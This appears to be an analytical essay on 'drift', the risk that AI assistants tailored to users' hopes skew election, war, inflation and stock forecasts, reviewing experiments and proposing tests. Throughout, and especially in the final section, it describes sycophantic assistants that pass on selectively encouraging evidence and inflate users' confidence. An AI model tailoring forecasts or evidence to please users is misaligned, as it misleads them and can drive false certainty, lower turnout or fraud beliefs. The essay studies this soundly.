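This test shows that the two audiences got different forecasts, but not which audience got the worse one. It also covers only one question. A claim about elections in general needs many questions, because the forecasts might differ by 12 points in one race and not at all in the next. Researchers can run the test before those races are over.

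### The missing experiment

To test the fourth premise directly, researchers could ask a model to forecast unresolved political events on the same day and with the same evidence, changing only the information it has about the user. The events should be unresolved because the results of past elections may be in the model's training data.

The tester should vary the user's hopes and beliefs separately. Before asking about a Senate race, for example, the tester could tell the model either who the user hopes will win or who the user thinks will win.

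| What the model learns | What a change in its forecast would show |
|---|---|
| The user votes Democratic | A response to party alone |
| The user hopes the Democrat wins | Wishful thinking on the user's behalf |
| A neighbour expects the Democrat to win | How much the model thinks an opinion is worth |
| The user expects the Democrat to win | The same, plus any sycophancy |
| The user hopes the Democrat wins but expects him to lose | Whether the model follows the hope or the belief |
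| The user keeps a houseplant | The effect of adding any personal detail |

Each political fact needs a Republican counterpart. Each question also needs to be asked about both the Democrat's chances and the Republican's, because OptimismBench suggests that the two answers don't always add up to 100%.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of the presidential vote in Pennsylvania, reports that trivial edits to the prompt changed simulated support for the Democrats from 36.2% to 58.6%. Swapping the order of the candidates in the answer format made some simulated swing voters change sides. A tester who used slightly different wordings for Democrats and Republicans could easily find a large drift caused by the wording rather than the party. To avoid this, the two versions should differ in as few words as possible, and each candidate should come first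 half the time.

To test the argument's fifth premise, that outside evidence reduces the drift, the tester should run every question once with recent polls and once without, and measure how much the drift changes. The tester should switch off the search tool for this comparison so that every user's forecast rests on the same evidence.

Studies also need to count refusals. If an assistant refused to discuss an election with Republicans more often than with Democrats, the remaining forecasts would not be a fair comparison. Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an experiment when more than 10% of its answers in any condition were missing, which excluded Claude Haiku 4.5 from all four experiments.

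This test would be inexpensive. Comparing a Democrat, a Republican and a user with no stated party would take 2,400 answers per model, with 40 questions, two wordings of each question and ten runs of each wording per user. If drift varied between questions with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average would have a standard error of about 1 point, so the test could detect an average drift of 2 or 3 points. The same questions would work for two assistants trained on opposing forums.

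Existing studies each cover part of this design. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models the same questions on behalf of Democrats and Republicans, but asked for opinions rather than probabilities. One of their follow-ups made 2,160 calls, with 30 questions, six introductions and two repetitions. Atwell and colleagues asked for probabilities and distinguished the user from a stranger, but they varied beliefs rather than hopes, and their questions were about conversations rather than politics. Yongsatianchot and Marsella varied hopes, but gave them to a character the model was playing. No published study appears to have combined opposing political users, stated hopes and forecasts of real events.

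The results so far suggest that the size of the effect depends on the user and the assistant. If a user only mentions her party and the assistant has good polls, its forecast will probably change little. If she keeps telling it that her candidate is going to win, the forecast could change by several points, because models in BASIL gave more weight to a user's opinion than to a stranger's. The effect is likely to be largest when the assistant itself has a partisan character, since models with such a character have come closest to human wishful thinking.

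## Elections, wars and markets compared

The argument's fifth premise is that polls, market prices and other outside evidence do not cancel any tilt that tailoring gives a model's probabilities. Whether that holds probably depends on the subject. A new poll appears almost every day before a major election, while during a war there may be no figure that both sides accept.

The kind of anchor also matters. If a prediction market gives the Democrats an 80% chance of winning the Senate, an assistant can copy that number. If a poll puts Ohio's Democrat 2 points ahead, the assistant still has to convert the lead into a probability, and the result depends on how large it expects polling errors to be. If those errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a lead of L points gives a chance of winning of

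Φ(L/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below L/σ. With a 2-point lead, the chance is 69% if σ is 4 points and 60% if σ is 8. An assistant tuned to Democrats might assume the smaller error and one tuned to Republicans the larger. Both would quote the same poll correctly, and their forecasts would still differ by 9 points.

### Ten chatbots and the midterms

Two weeks before the 2026 midterms, Wheeler asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, which party would win the House and the Senate, and how many governors each party would have (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, 2026). He told them to read the polls, the betting markets and his own election model first. All ten predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without the polls, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate.

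The unanimous answer was correct. The Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). The chatbots had also predicted between 24 and 27 Democratic governors. The party started with 24 and took four governorships from the Republicans, so even the highest prediction was slightly too low, unless the party lost governorships elsewhere.

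Ten matching answers from chatbots are much weaker evidence than ten independent answers, because the chatbots draw on the same few websites. Wheeler describes the matching answers as a single opinion. But if every chatbot relies on the same sources, a Democrat and a Republican should also get the same answer, so shared sources would keep predictions from shifting toward what each community hopes for.

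The split without polls does not have to be a sign of bias. The Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and Mesa writes that in March few people thought the Democrats could win both chambers. A chatbot relying on older training data had good reason to expect the Republicans to keep the Senate.

This was an informal trial by one writer with an openly political newsletter, and his own model was among the sources he told the chatbots to read. He also took only one answer from each chatbot per round, so some of the split could be random. If ten chatbots each answered by tossing a coin, they would split 5 to 5 or 6 to 4 about two-thirds of the time.

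The trial did not vary the audience, so it could not measure drift. A forecast that only names a winner could also hide drift when an election has a clear favourite. The forecasting site Silver Bulletin gave the Democrats an 80.1% chance of winning the Senate. Suppose an assistant averages that number with its audience's own estimate, which is 65% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans. It would tell Democrats about 73% and Republicans about 58%. Both groups would hear that the Democrats are likely to win, even though the two forecasts differ by 15 points.

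A good year for one party can also make its supporters' optimism look like skill. In the real Ohio race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted. The invented Democrat's forecast of 58% would have had a Brier score of 0.18 for that race, and the Republican's 46% would have had a worse score of 0.29. An assistant that raised every Democrat's chances by 10 points would probably have scored well in 2026, and its developer could easily have mistaken this for good judgment.

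### Choosing a candidate and predicting a winner

Many studies of AI and elections do not test whether models can predict the winner. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, Ricciuti (2025) asked four models to vote in imaginary elections between real politicians from ten countries, with each model voting 100 times per country. In the German contest, the models chose the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz in 374 of 400 answers, chose the conservative Friedrich Merz in 11, and refused to choose in 15. Merz's party had won the real election the month before. These answers would have been very poor forecasts, but the question was about the models' preferences.

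Simulations such as *FlockVote* come closer to a forecast, because a researcher can add up the simulated votes and name a winner. But the model simulates individual voters rather than estimating a candidate's chances, and errors in how it simulates them can change the total.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined forecasts of candidates' favourability. It used data from an earlier project by Cen and colleagues, who asked models almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign to predict how voters would answer exit-poll questions, including whether they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. The paper compared the answers from nine model versions with five opinion polls. All nine overestimated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was well above 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller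 and did not all go in the same direction.

Versions with internet access were not consistently more accurate, which is evidence against the idea that public polls will correct a model automatically. These models had to find and use the evidence themselves, whereas Wheeler told his chatbots to read the polls and ForecastBench puts the market price in the question. Current assistants search much better than the 2024 models did, so the problem may now be smaller. The error is also not drift, because Parikh and colleagues used only questions that said nothing about the user.

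### Forecasts that depend on who wins

Voters also want to know what will happen if their candidate wins. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Max Ghenis, who runs the nonprofit PolicyEngine, asked models to forecast conditions in 2025 under Harris or Trump. Each prompt supplied past figures and asked for a scene set in January 2026 in which an expert, such as a Federal Reserve economist, reviewed the previous year's data and stated the 2025 figure. Ghenis ran 500 trials for each model and measure.

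GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Grok all predicted better results under Harris. GPT-4o's forecast of income per person was $388 higher under Harris than under Trump, and Grok's was $802 higher. Grok also had a larger gap for poverty, at 3.4 percentage points compared with GPT-4o's 1.8. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, supported Trump, so these forecasts are surprising if a model takes its owner's side. Claude and Gemini refused to make the predictions.

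These forecasts may reflect what economists had written about the candidates' plans, so they do not prove that the models favoured Harris. But they do show a political difference in numerical forecasts as well as in tone. Little evidence constrains such forecasts, because polls do not measure how the economy would do under each candidate, and nobody can ever check the forecast for the candidate who loses. If tailoring affects any election forecasts, it could easily affect these, and adding one sentence about the user to Ghenis's prompts would be enough to test this.

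### Wars

War forecasts often lack an agreed base rate. Suppose a user asks whether a ceasefire will last the winter. Perhaps 60% of all recent ceasefires lasted that long, but only one of the five in this war did. The base rate is 60% or 20%, depending on which cases the assistant counts. An assistant could therefore give a user who hopes for peace the higher number without misreporting any case.

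Even the facts about the present are uncertain in a war. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, a statistical analysis of the war in Ukraine, found that each side probably overestimates the other's troop losses, and that Russian sources underestimate Russia's own. If two armies have lost the same number of soldiers, and each counts its own losses correctly but doubles the other's, each side's figures will show the enemy losing twice as many soldiers. The two sides' loss ratios then differ by a factor of four, so an assistant given only one side's reports could get a very different idea of who was winning from an assistant given only the other's.

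The language of a question can affect which version of events a model gives. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes. Estimates were about 27% lower, give or take 11 points, in the attacker's language than in the language of the group under attack.

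These are estimates of past events, not forecasts, and GPT-3.5 is a very old model. But the result shows that an assistant can give two national audiences different estimates without a profile or partisan training. A Hebrew speaker need not mention her nationality or hopes, and she is unlikely to compare her answer with the Arabic one. The University of Zurich warned in its announcement of the study that most users would struggle to detect such differences.

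A model's country of origin has a less consistent effect. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, had four models rate six world leaders on a scale of 1 to 5. China's DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, and its rating rose when the researchers asked in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But DeepSeek rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi, and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings among countries and organisations. The French model Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

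The study also found that when GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek expressed a more favourable view of a leader, they agreed more with false claims that praised him. A favourable view had less effect on their agreement with false attacks on him. If a forecast depended on such claims, for example about a leader's past victories, a favourable view of him could make it too optimistic. The researchers did not ask for forecasts, so this is a guess.

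*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat countries equally when the facts are the same. The researchers described invented attacks, swapped the attacker and the target, and asked seven models to analyse each version under international law. Another model scored the differences between the two answers from 0 to 15. Every model's answers differed more for countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than for fictional countries or peaceful neighbours. The average score was 0.5 to 2.1 points higher, depending on the model.

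Long answers always differ somewhat, so the peaceful and fictional pairs are a useful control. They show that part of the inconsistency came from what the models associated with particular countries. Some models refused to answer, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries, which accounted for much of their inconsistency.

All this work measured facts, ratings or legal analysis. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested forecasts, using four models and 150 questions from prediction sites. Of these, 25 were about geopolitics, a category that covers conflicts, trade and diplomacy. The models answered between 84% and 88% of these yes-or-no geopolitical questions correctly. Those scores may overstate their forecasting skill, because such questions often ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and "no" may usually be right.

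Some geopolitical questions also have a market price, so forecasts about war can sometimes be compared with one. But a price for "Will there be a ceasefire by March?" does not indicate who will win, and two governments can both claim victory when the fighting stops. A hopeful citizen's assistant could be wrong for years before she had clear evidence of it.

### Hope without a party

Democrats and Republicans differ in their values, news sources and views of the economy, as well as in which candidate they hope will win. When a model is given a user's party, it is therefore hard to tell whether it is responding to her hopes or to something else about her.

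Investors are a simpler case. Someone who owns shares in a company hopes the price will rise, while someone who has bet against them by selling short hopes it will fall. The two can be alike in every other way, and one person can switch between the two positions in a day. A tester could tell an assistant that the user owns a share, has shorted it or has no position, and ask for the same forecast each time. Owning a share is also weak evidence about its future price, because every buyer needs a seller.

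Market forecasts would produce results quickly. Detecting a 10-point tilt by comparing Brier scores takes about 400 independent results, and thousands of listed companies can supply that many, while elections cannot. The tester should ask whether each company's stock will outperform the market, since otherwise one crash would affect the outcome of almost every forecast.

Investor forums could also provide training text, but people join a company's forum partly because they already expect its shares to rise. Differences between models trained on two forums would therefore reflect members' expectations as well as their hopes. Randomly assigning the user's position avoids this problem.

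### Optimism and trends in stock forecasts

Existing tests show how a model forecasts when it has no information about the user. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank how they would perform the next week. Over 1,283 such contests, it gave the most weight to the most recent returns, as people do. But stocks that have just risen tend to fall back slightly over such short periods, so those it ranked highly tended to do worse.

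Forecasts that simply extend price trends could match investors' hopes by coincidence, even if the model has no information about those investors. People often take an interest in a company after its shares have risen, so a forum's members may be most excited just when the model predicts the largest gains.

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to predict the next month's, in 500 randomly chosen cases. The past returns averaged 1.38% a month and the returns that followed averaged 1.12%, but GPT-4o predicted 2.0% on average. Compounded over a year, the actual rate gives a gain of about 14% and the predicted rate about 27%. GPT-4o also gave ranges meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time, but they contained it only 69% of the time.

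The model could have calculated the past average from the figures in every prompt, and that average would have been a good anchor. In OptimismBench, models copied a stated base rate exactly. An anchor seems to work much better when the question states it than when the model has to calculate it from a series of figures.

Prompting only partly reduced the trend-following. Chen and colleagues tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and telling the model to avoid human biases. Their most effective prompt, which asked the model to reflect on a well-known paper about investors' expectations, reduced the trend-following by about 30%. Fine-tuning may work better, since *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same bias in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and corrected it that way. If training can remove a bias from numerical forecasts, training on excited shareholders' posts could presumably add one.

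None of this is drift. Too much optimism about every stock misleads shareholders and short sellers alike, although shareholders will enjoy it more.

### Two economists and the same data

Inflation forecasts test more directly whether a description in the prompt can change a model's forecast. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) had Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o forecast US inflation in 2021, when prices rose much faster than most experts had expected. One version of the prompt described an economist who had worked through the high inflation of the 1970s, and the other described one whose career began in the mid-2000s, after decades of low inflation. Both versions contained the same data and instructions, and each model answered five times at each date.

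The experienced economist's forecast was always higher. The table shows the average forecast for the whole year, in percent. The last column spreads the gap over only the months the models still had to forecast.

| Data release | Experienced economist | Young economist | Gap | Months left to forecast | Gap per forecast month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.87 | 2.42 | 1.45 | 12 | 1.45 |
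| April 2021 | 5.33 | 3.63 | 1.70 | 9 | 2.27 |
| October 2021 | 6.08 | 5.70 | 0.38 | 3 | 1.52 |

Stevanović interprets the small gap in October as a sign that the young economist had learned from the new data. But nine of the twelve months were already known by then, so the two forecasts for the year could not differ much. For the remaining three months, the economists disagreed by about 1.5 points, as they had in January, so the new data had done little to reconcile their views of what would come next.

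The same could happen with election polls. Polls can lead two tailored assistants to agree on who is ahead today while they still disagree widely about whether the lead will last.

This experiment nearly fits the definition of drift, since only a short description changed. However, the description was of the forecaster rather than the user. It also gave the two economists different experiences rather than different hopes, and most people do not hope for inflation.

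Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, tested how models weigh personal news against national news. They told three models to act as the head of a household or a company's chief executive, and to update a forecast that the household's income or the company's profits would grow by 3%. As the head of a household, GPT-4o lowered its forecast to 2.38% when the personal news was good and the national economic news was bad, and to 1.25% when the personal news was bad and the national news was good. The two shocks were the same size, so GPT-4o gave more weight to the personal news.

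That is sensible for a household's own income but would be a mistake when forecasting a Senate race, where a volunteer's encouraging day in Toledo should count for much less than a statewide poll. The experiment does not show whether models distinguish between the two cases.

### American and Chinese models

The best evidence on how information affects forecasts comes from a comparison of two models with different training data. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and China's DeepSeek R1 to predict the share price and earnings per share of nearly 5,000 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The predictions were for 31 December 2024, about six months after the models' training data ended.

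The American model was more optimistic than DeepSeek about Chinese companies. Its price forecasts were higher by 12.5% of the average share price, and its earnings forecasts by 68% of average earnings. It was also less accurate, with errors about 12% larger for prices and 68% larger for earnings. People usually favour companies from their own country, so if the models had simply copied that habit, the American model would have been less optimistic than DeepSeek.

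The researchers looked for the cause in news coverage. Many Chinese companies receive little or none in the United States. The American model was most optimistic when the American press had missed bad news, and too pessimistic when the press had missed good news. The gap was smaller for Chinese companies listed in the United States and not significant for American companies.

Cao and colleagues then gave both models summaries of two years of Chinese news about each company. The gap in price and earnings forecasts disappeared as the American model became less optimistic and DeepSeek's forecasts stayed the same. The two models also agreed about invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so a general attitude toward China probably doesn't explain the gap.

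This result supports both sides of the argument about drift. It shows that two models can give very different forecasts because they have different information, even if neither slants its forecasts to please anyone, but that giving them the same evidence can remove the difference. The fifth premise is therefore doubtful when each assistant reads the same full set of news, and much more plausible when each reads its own community's selection.

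### What a community's news can do

A selective news feed can bias a forecast even if every article is accurate. Suppose a company has had five pieces of good news and five of bad news, and each one should raise or lower the odds that its shares will beat the market by a factor of 1.2. Together they cancel out, and the chance is 50%. But shareholders have posted all the good news and only one piece of bad news on their forum. An assistant that treats the forum as complete will multiply the odds by 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, and give a chance of 67%. An assistant that does the same with a short sellers' forum with the opposite selection will give 33%.

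A careful forecaster would ask what each forum had left out. An assistant might do this too, but correcting for missing stories is harder than reading the stories a forum includes. Such omissions are a realistic risk for political forecasts, because models already cite different articles when they remember a preference for one publisher.

More news does not always improve a forecast, even when nobody selected it for political reasons. Karkar and Chopra asked their models each question again with up to ten excerpts from articles published before the question appeared. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the four models.

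| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

News helped with finance and hurt with entertainment. The changes for politics and geopolitics are one and five answers in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Some of the Brier scores Karkar and Chopra report do not fit these results. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right, so its score should be at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34 if its answers match its probabilities, but the reported score is 0.40. The model may sometimes have given its confidence in "no" where the calculation needed the probability of "yes".

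One mistake was on the question of whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model correctly answered "no" with high confidence. After reading headlines that such an increase was likely, it treated the speculation as a decision and answered "yes" with 65% confidence.

Another model put too much weight on recent events. It correctly rated the S&P 500 share index unlikely to be above 6,050 on 13 June, giving this a 34% chance, but raised the chance to 54% after reading articles about record highs. In a third error, a model confused MATS, a research training programme, with the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. After reading news about the show, it changed a correct answer about whether MATS applications would open in March to a wrong one.

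Many political and investor forums contain rumours and excitement about recent events. A supporter who posts that a rival candidate is about to withdraw may be repeating speculation, and an assistant that makes the same mistake as in the tariff question will give the supporter's candidate a higher probability of winning. These four models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. But the mistake doesn't depend on flattery, so an assistant that isn't sycophantic could still make it.

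### When the model already knows the result

Researchers often test forecasts on past events because the outcomes are already known. But a model's training data may include those outcomes. If the data includes Trump's 2024 win, the model can "predict" his victory without any skill at forecasting.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not reliably work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models economic figures from spring 2005 and told them to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. One prompt gave the date as May 2005 and asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. Another contained the same figures but gave the date as February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should make the same forecasts in both cases, but none of the models passed this test.

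For the 2005 prompt, the Chinese model Kimi K2 predicted that the rate would rise from 3% to 5%, citing the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s. The actual rate in May 2006 was 5%. The model might have remembered this figure, but a reader who saw only its explanation would have no reason to suspect so.

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* looks for the same problem in stock forecasts. It gives a model only a company and a date, and asks whether the shares rose or fell the next day. A model that can answer correctly must have memorised something. The test then checks whether the model's forecasts from news headlines are more accurate for the companies and dates it seems to remember, which would mean that some of its apparent skill is memory.

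Leaked results make a model look more accurate, but they can also make drift look smaller. Suppose a forecast gives weight k to the remembered result and the rest to the model's tailored estimate. The remembered result is the same for both audiences, so

measured drift = (1 − k) × actual drift

If k is 0.8, an actual drift of 15 points will appear as 3. A researcher who tested tailored assistants on the 2024 election could wrongly conclude that tailoring hardly matters, when the drift looked small because the result was already available to both assistants.

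The inflation experiment may have this problem. Its models had learned about 2021 during training, and Stevanović assumes that this knowledge raised both economists' forecasts by the same amount, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If the knowledge instead pulled both forecasts toward the true figure, it would have moved the young economist's forecast more, because that forecast was further off. The real effect of the descriptions would then be larger than the one in the table.

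Cao and colleagues asked about a date after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the outcome in training. Models with search tools can still find it, however. Karkar and Chopra limited their news searches by date and still found articles from after the questions appeared, which they had to remove. The 2026 midterms are now a poor test for any model trained after November, so researchers who want to measure drift in election forecasts will need older models without search, or elections that have not happened yet.

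On present evidence, anchors are most likely to cancel drift in a well-polled election and least likely to do so in a war.

| Subject | Available anchor | When the outcome becomes clear | Evidence so far | What these studies leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Frequent polls and market prices | Usually within days | Ten chatbots agreed on the Senate with polls and split without them | Probabilities for supporters of opposing parties |
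| Wars | Few agreed figures, with market prices for some questions | Often after months or years, and sometimes never | Models answered most geopolitical questions correctly; language and nationality changed answers about deaths, leaders and law | Forecasts for citizens of opposing countries |
| Inflation | Official monthly data and professional forecasts | Every month | A description of the forecaster changed forecasts by about 1.5 to 2.3 points per month | Forecasts for users with different hopes |
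| Share prices | Current prices and past returns | Any trading day | Models were too optimistic and followed trends; shared news removed a gap between American and Chinese models | Forecasts for shareholders and short sellers |

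## What a hopeful forecast does to the people who rely on it

Suppose assistants overstate the chances of each user's preferred candidate by a few percentage points. Someone who reads the number once and forgets it is barely harmed. The risk is greater for someone who asks every evening, or who uses the answer to decide whether to vote or place a bet. No study appears to have followed people who received tailored election forecasts, so the evidence comes from research on agreeable chatbots, public forecasts and disappointed voters.

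### How agreement builds confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a user who reasons perfectly but is wrong about where her evidence comes from. She tells the assistant her hypothesis, such as that the Democrat will win Ohio, and asks for news. An honest assistant ignores the hypothesis and picks a typical piece of evidence. A sycophantic one picks the kind of evidence she would see if the hypothesis were true. She treats either answer as typical evidence and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

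With honest answers, she gradually learns the truth. With sycophantic ones, Batista and Griffiths prove that her belief doesn't move on average:

average of p(h | d) = p(h)

Here h is any hypothesis and d is the assistant's answer. The proof assumes that the user states each hypothesis with a probability equal to her degree of belief in it. Each answer then comes up as often as she expects, so the answers can't shift her beliefs on average.

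For example, suppose 60% of news stories are good for the Democrat if he is going to win, and 40% if he is going to lose. A user who gives him a 60% chance will get good news 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Good news raises her estimate to 69% and bad news lowers it to 50%, for an average of 60%.

Individual users can still become very confident. If a user starts at 50% and tells the assistant every time that the Democrat will win, about six in ten answers will be good news, whatever the true state of the race. Each good answer multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each bad one divides them by 1.5. The table shows her typical estimate if the Democrat is going to lose.

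| Consultations | With sycophantic answers | With honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 84% | 16% |
| 50 | 98% | 2% |

Committed partisans don't fit the assumption behind the proof, because they nearly always ask about their own side's victory. If the user who starts at 60% asks about her side's victory, her average estimate after one answer is 61.5%. Republicans' estimates would move the other way, so a survey of all voters might show no change while the two parties' expectations grew further apart.

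Batista and Griffiths tested the theory with 557 adults, who tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, while one told to contradict it might offer 2-8-14.

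| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses. Participants became more confident, although very few found the rule. Random sequences worked far better because they often ruled out a wrong guess. More people in the random-sequence group left before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), which may have distorted the group's average confidence.

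This experiment measured confidence about a puzzle rather than a forecast, and participants had no reason to hope for a particular rule. Voters also get news from sources other than a chatbot. Still, the effect appeared within three rounds, even with an ordinary chatbot that had not been told to flatter anyone.

### True answers and warnings

An assistant can mislead a user with true stories alone. Suppose she hopes the Democrat will win, but he is going to lose, so each story has a 40% chance of being good news for him. If the assistant finds two stories each time and passes on the more encouraging one, she will get good news 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If she assumes the stories were picked at random, she will grow more confident that he will win.

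Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations with evidence of this strength. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of sycophancy, and counted how often a perfectly rational user became at least 99% confident of something false. This rarely happened with an impartial chatbot, but happened in half of the conversations when every answer was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent evidence.

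Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Even when only one answer in ten was sycophantic, users became certain of a false belief significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Warning users also helped, but they still had to work out from the chatbot's answers how sycophantic it was. True but selected evidence misled these users more often than invented evidence did, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

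These are simulations in which the chatbot is the only source of information. Real users reason less well than the simulated ones, but they can also get information elsewhere. The results still suggest that checking an assistant's facts will not be enough to prevent its hopeful forecasts from inflating a user's confidence.

### Whether hopeful supporters stay at home

A standard theory says that people vote if

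P × B + D > C

where P is the chance that their vote decides the election, B is the benefit of their side winning, D is their sense of duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes a race look safe lowers P, so a hopeful supporter may decide not to bother.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found that in US election surveys, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. This correlation alone doesn't show that confidence makes people less likely to vote, since people who follow politics less might both misjudge a race and skip the vote.

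To test the cause, the researchers had 1,171 people play a voting game. Players paid $1 to vote for their team, then gained $2 if the team won or lost $2 if it lost. Before each decision, they saw a randomly chosen probability of victory and a projected vote share. A probability 20 points above even odds reduced voting by 3.4%, and one 40 points above reduced it by 6.9%. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

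At the same rate, telling an Ohio Democrat that her candidate has a 58% chance in a tied race would reduce her chance of voting by about 1.4%. But the effect in the game depended on the forecast's distance from even odds, so optimism would lower turnout among a favourite's supporters and raise it among an underdog's. If a candidate's true chance is 30%, a forecast of 40% makes the race look closer and would raise turnout among his supporters by about 1.7%.

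Other researchers dispute that forecasts affect turnout. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) reviews the argument. Nate Silver objected that the survey experiment behind the claim showed people to be underconfident. Gelman could not find support for this in the paper, but there is some. Participants who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning underestimated that chance, putting it at only 70% on average. They also overestimated his share of the vote, expecting 64.6%, while people shown the equivalent vote share of 55% expected 56.5%.

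Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar experiments with Lucy Shen, found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. One of the *Projecting Confidence* researchers replied that intentions are a poor test, because 93% of people in their own survey said they would vote. The game avoids this problem by charging people to vote, but a $2 loss in the game is very different from an election defeat.

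Stronger evidence comes from the French overseas territories, where people used to vote after exit polls from the mainland came out. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that found this lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. But an exit poll leaves far less doubt about the result than a forecast of 58% does.

### When the expected win does not come

Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, 87% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats expected their candidate to win, according to Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024). In the same survey, 38% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats didn't expect a close race. Bright Line Watch warned that such expectations create an opening for claims of fraud.

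Psychologists have found that optimists are more disappointed than pessimists when things go badly. In *Suspicious Minds*, Mongrain (2023) used surveys from six US presidential elections between 1996 and 2020 to test whether voters surprised by their candidate's loss also trust elections less. In most years, surprise made little or no difference. In 2020, losing voters who had not foreseen defeat rated the fairness of vote counting 0.51 points lower, on a four-point scale, than those who had. The gap was 0.88 points among those who had expected an easy victory and 0.35 among those who had expected a close one.

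Surprise alone can't explain this result, because winners who had not expected to win also trusted the count less, by 0.30 points. Good news should not have made them suspicious. In 2016, very few Democrats foresaw Trump's victory, yet Mongrain found no clear effect of surprise on their trust.

The 2020 election differed because Trump told his supporters both that he would win easily and that the Democrats would cheat. Anyone who believed the first claim was likely to believe the second. Mongrain compared people's answers before and after that election, and the gap among the losing side's voters remained after he allowed for their earlier trust. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but he did not randomly assign voters' expectations.

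Theory also gives reason to expect very confident supporters to suspect fraud when their candidate is declared the loser. *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* (2023) argues that partisan differences in beliefs about fraud may come from reasonable attempts to explain the evidence, rather than from motivated reasoning. An announced defeat can mean that the candidate lost or that someone stole the election, and a person who was certain of victory will find it hard to accept that the candidate lost.

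Suppose a supporter gives her candidate a probability p of truly winning the vote, and thinks there is a probability f that fraud would turn such a win into an announced defeat. After the defeat, the probability she should give to fraud is

pf / (pf + 1 − p)

If f is 5%, her suspicion depends heavily on how confident she was.

| Her forecast of a win | Probability she gives to fraud after a defeat |
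|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 58% | 6% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 98% | 71% |

A few points of drift barely change her conclusion. But the user who reached 98% after consulting a sycophantic assistant fifty times would now think fraud was the more likely explanation. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* gives a similar account of people who still believed the 2020 election was rigged after courts had thrown out lawsuit after lawsuit. They may have been reasoning correctly from extremely lopsided starting beliefs.

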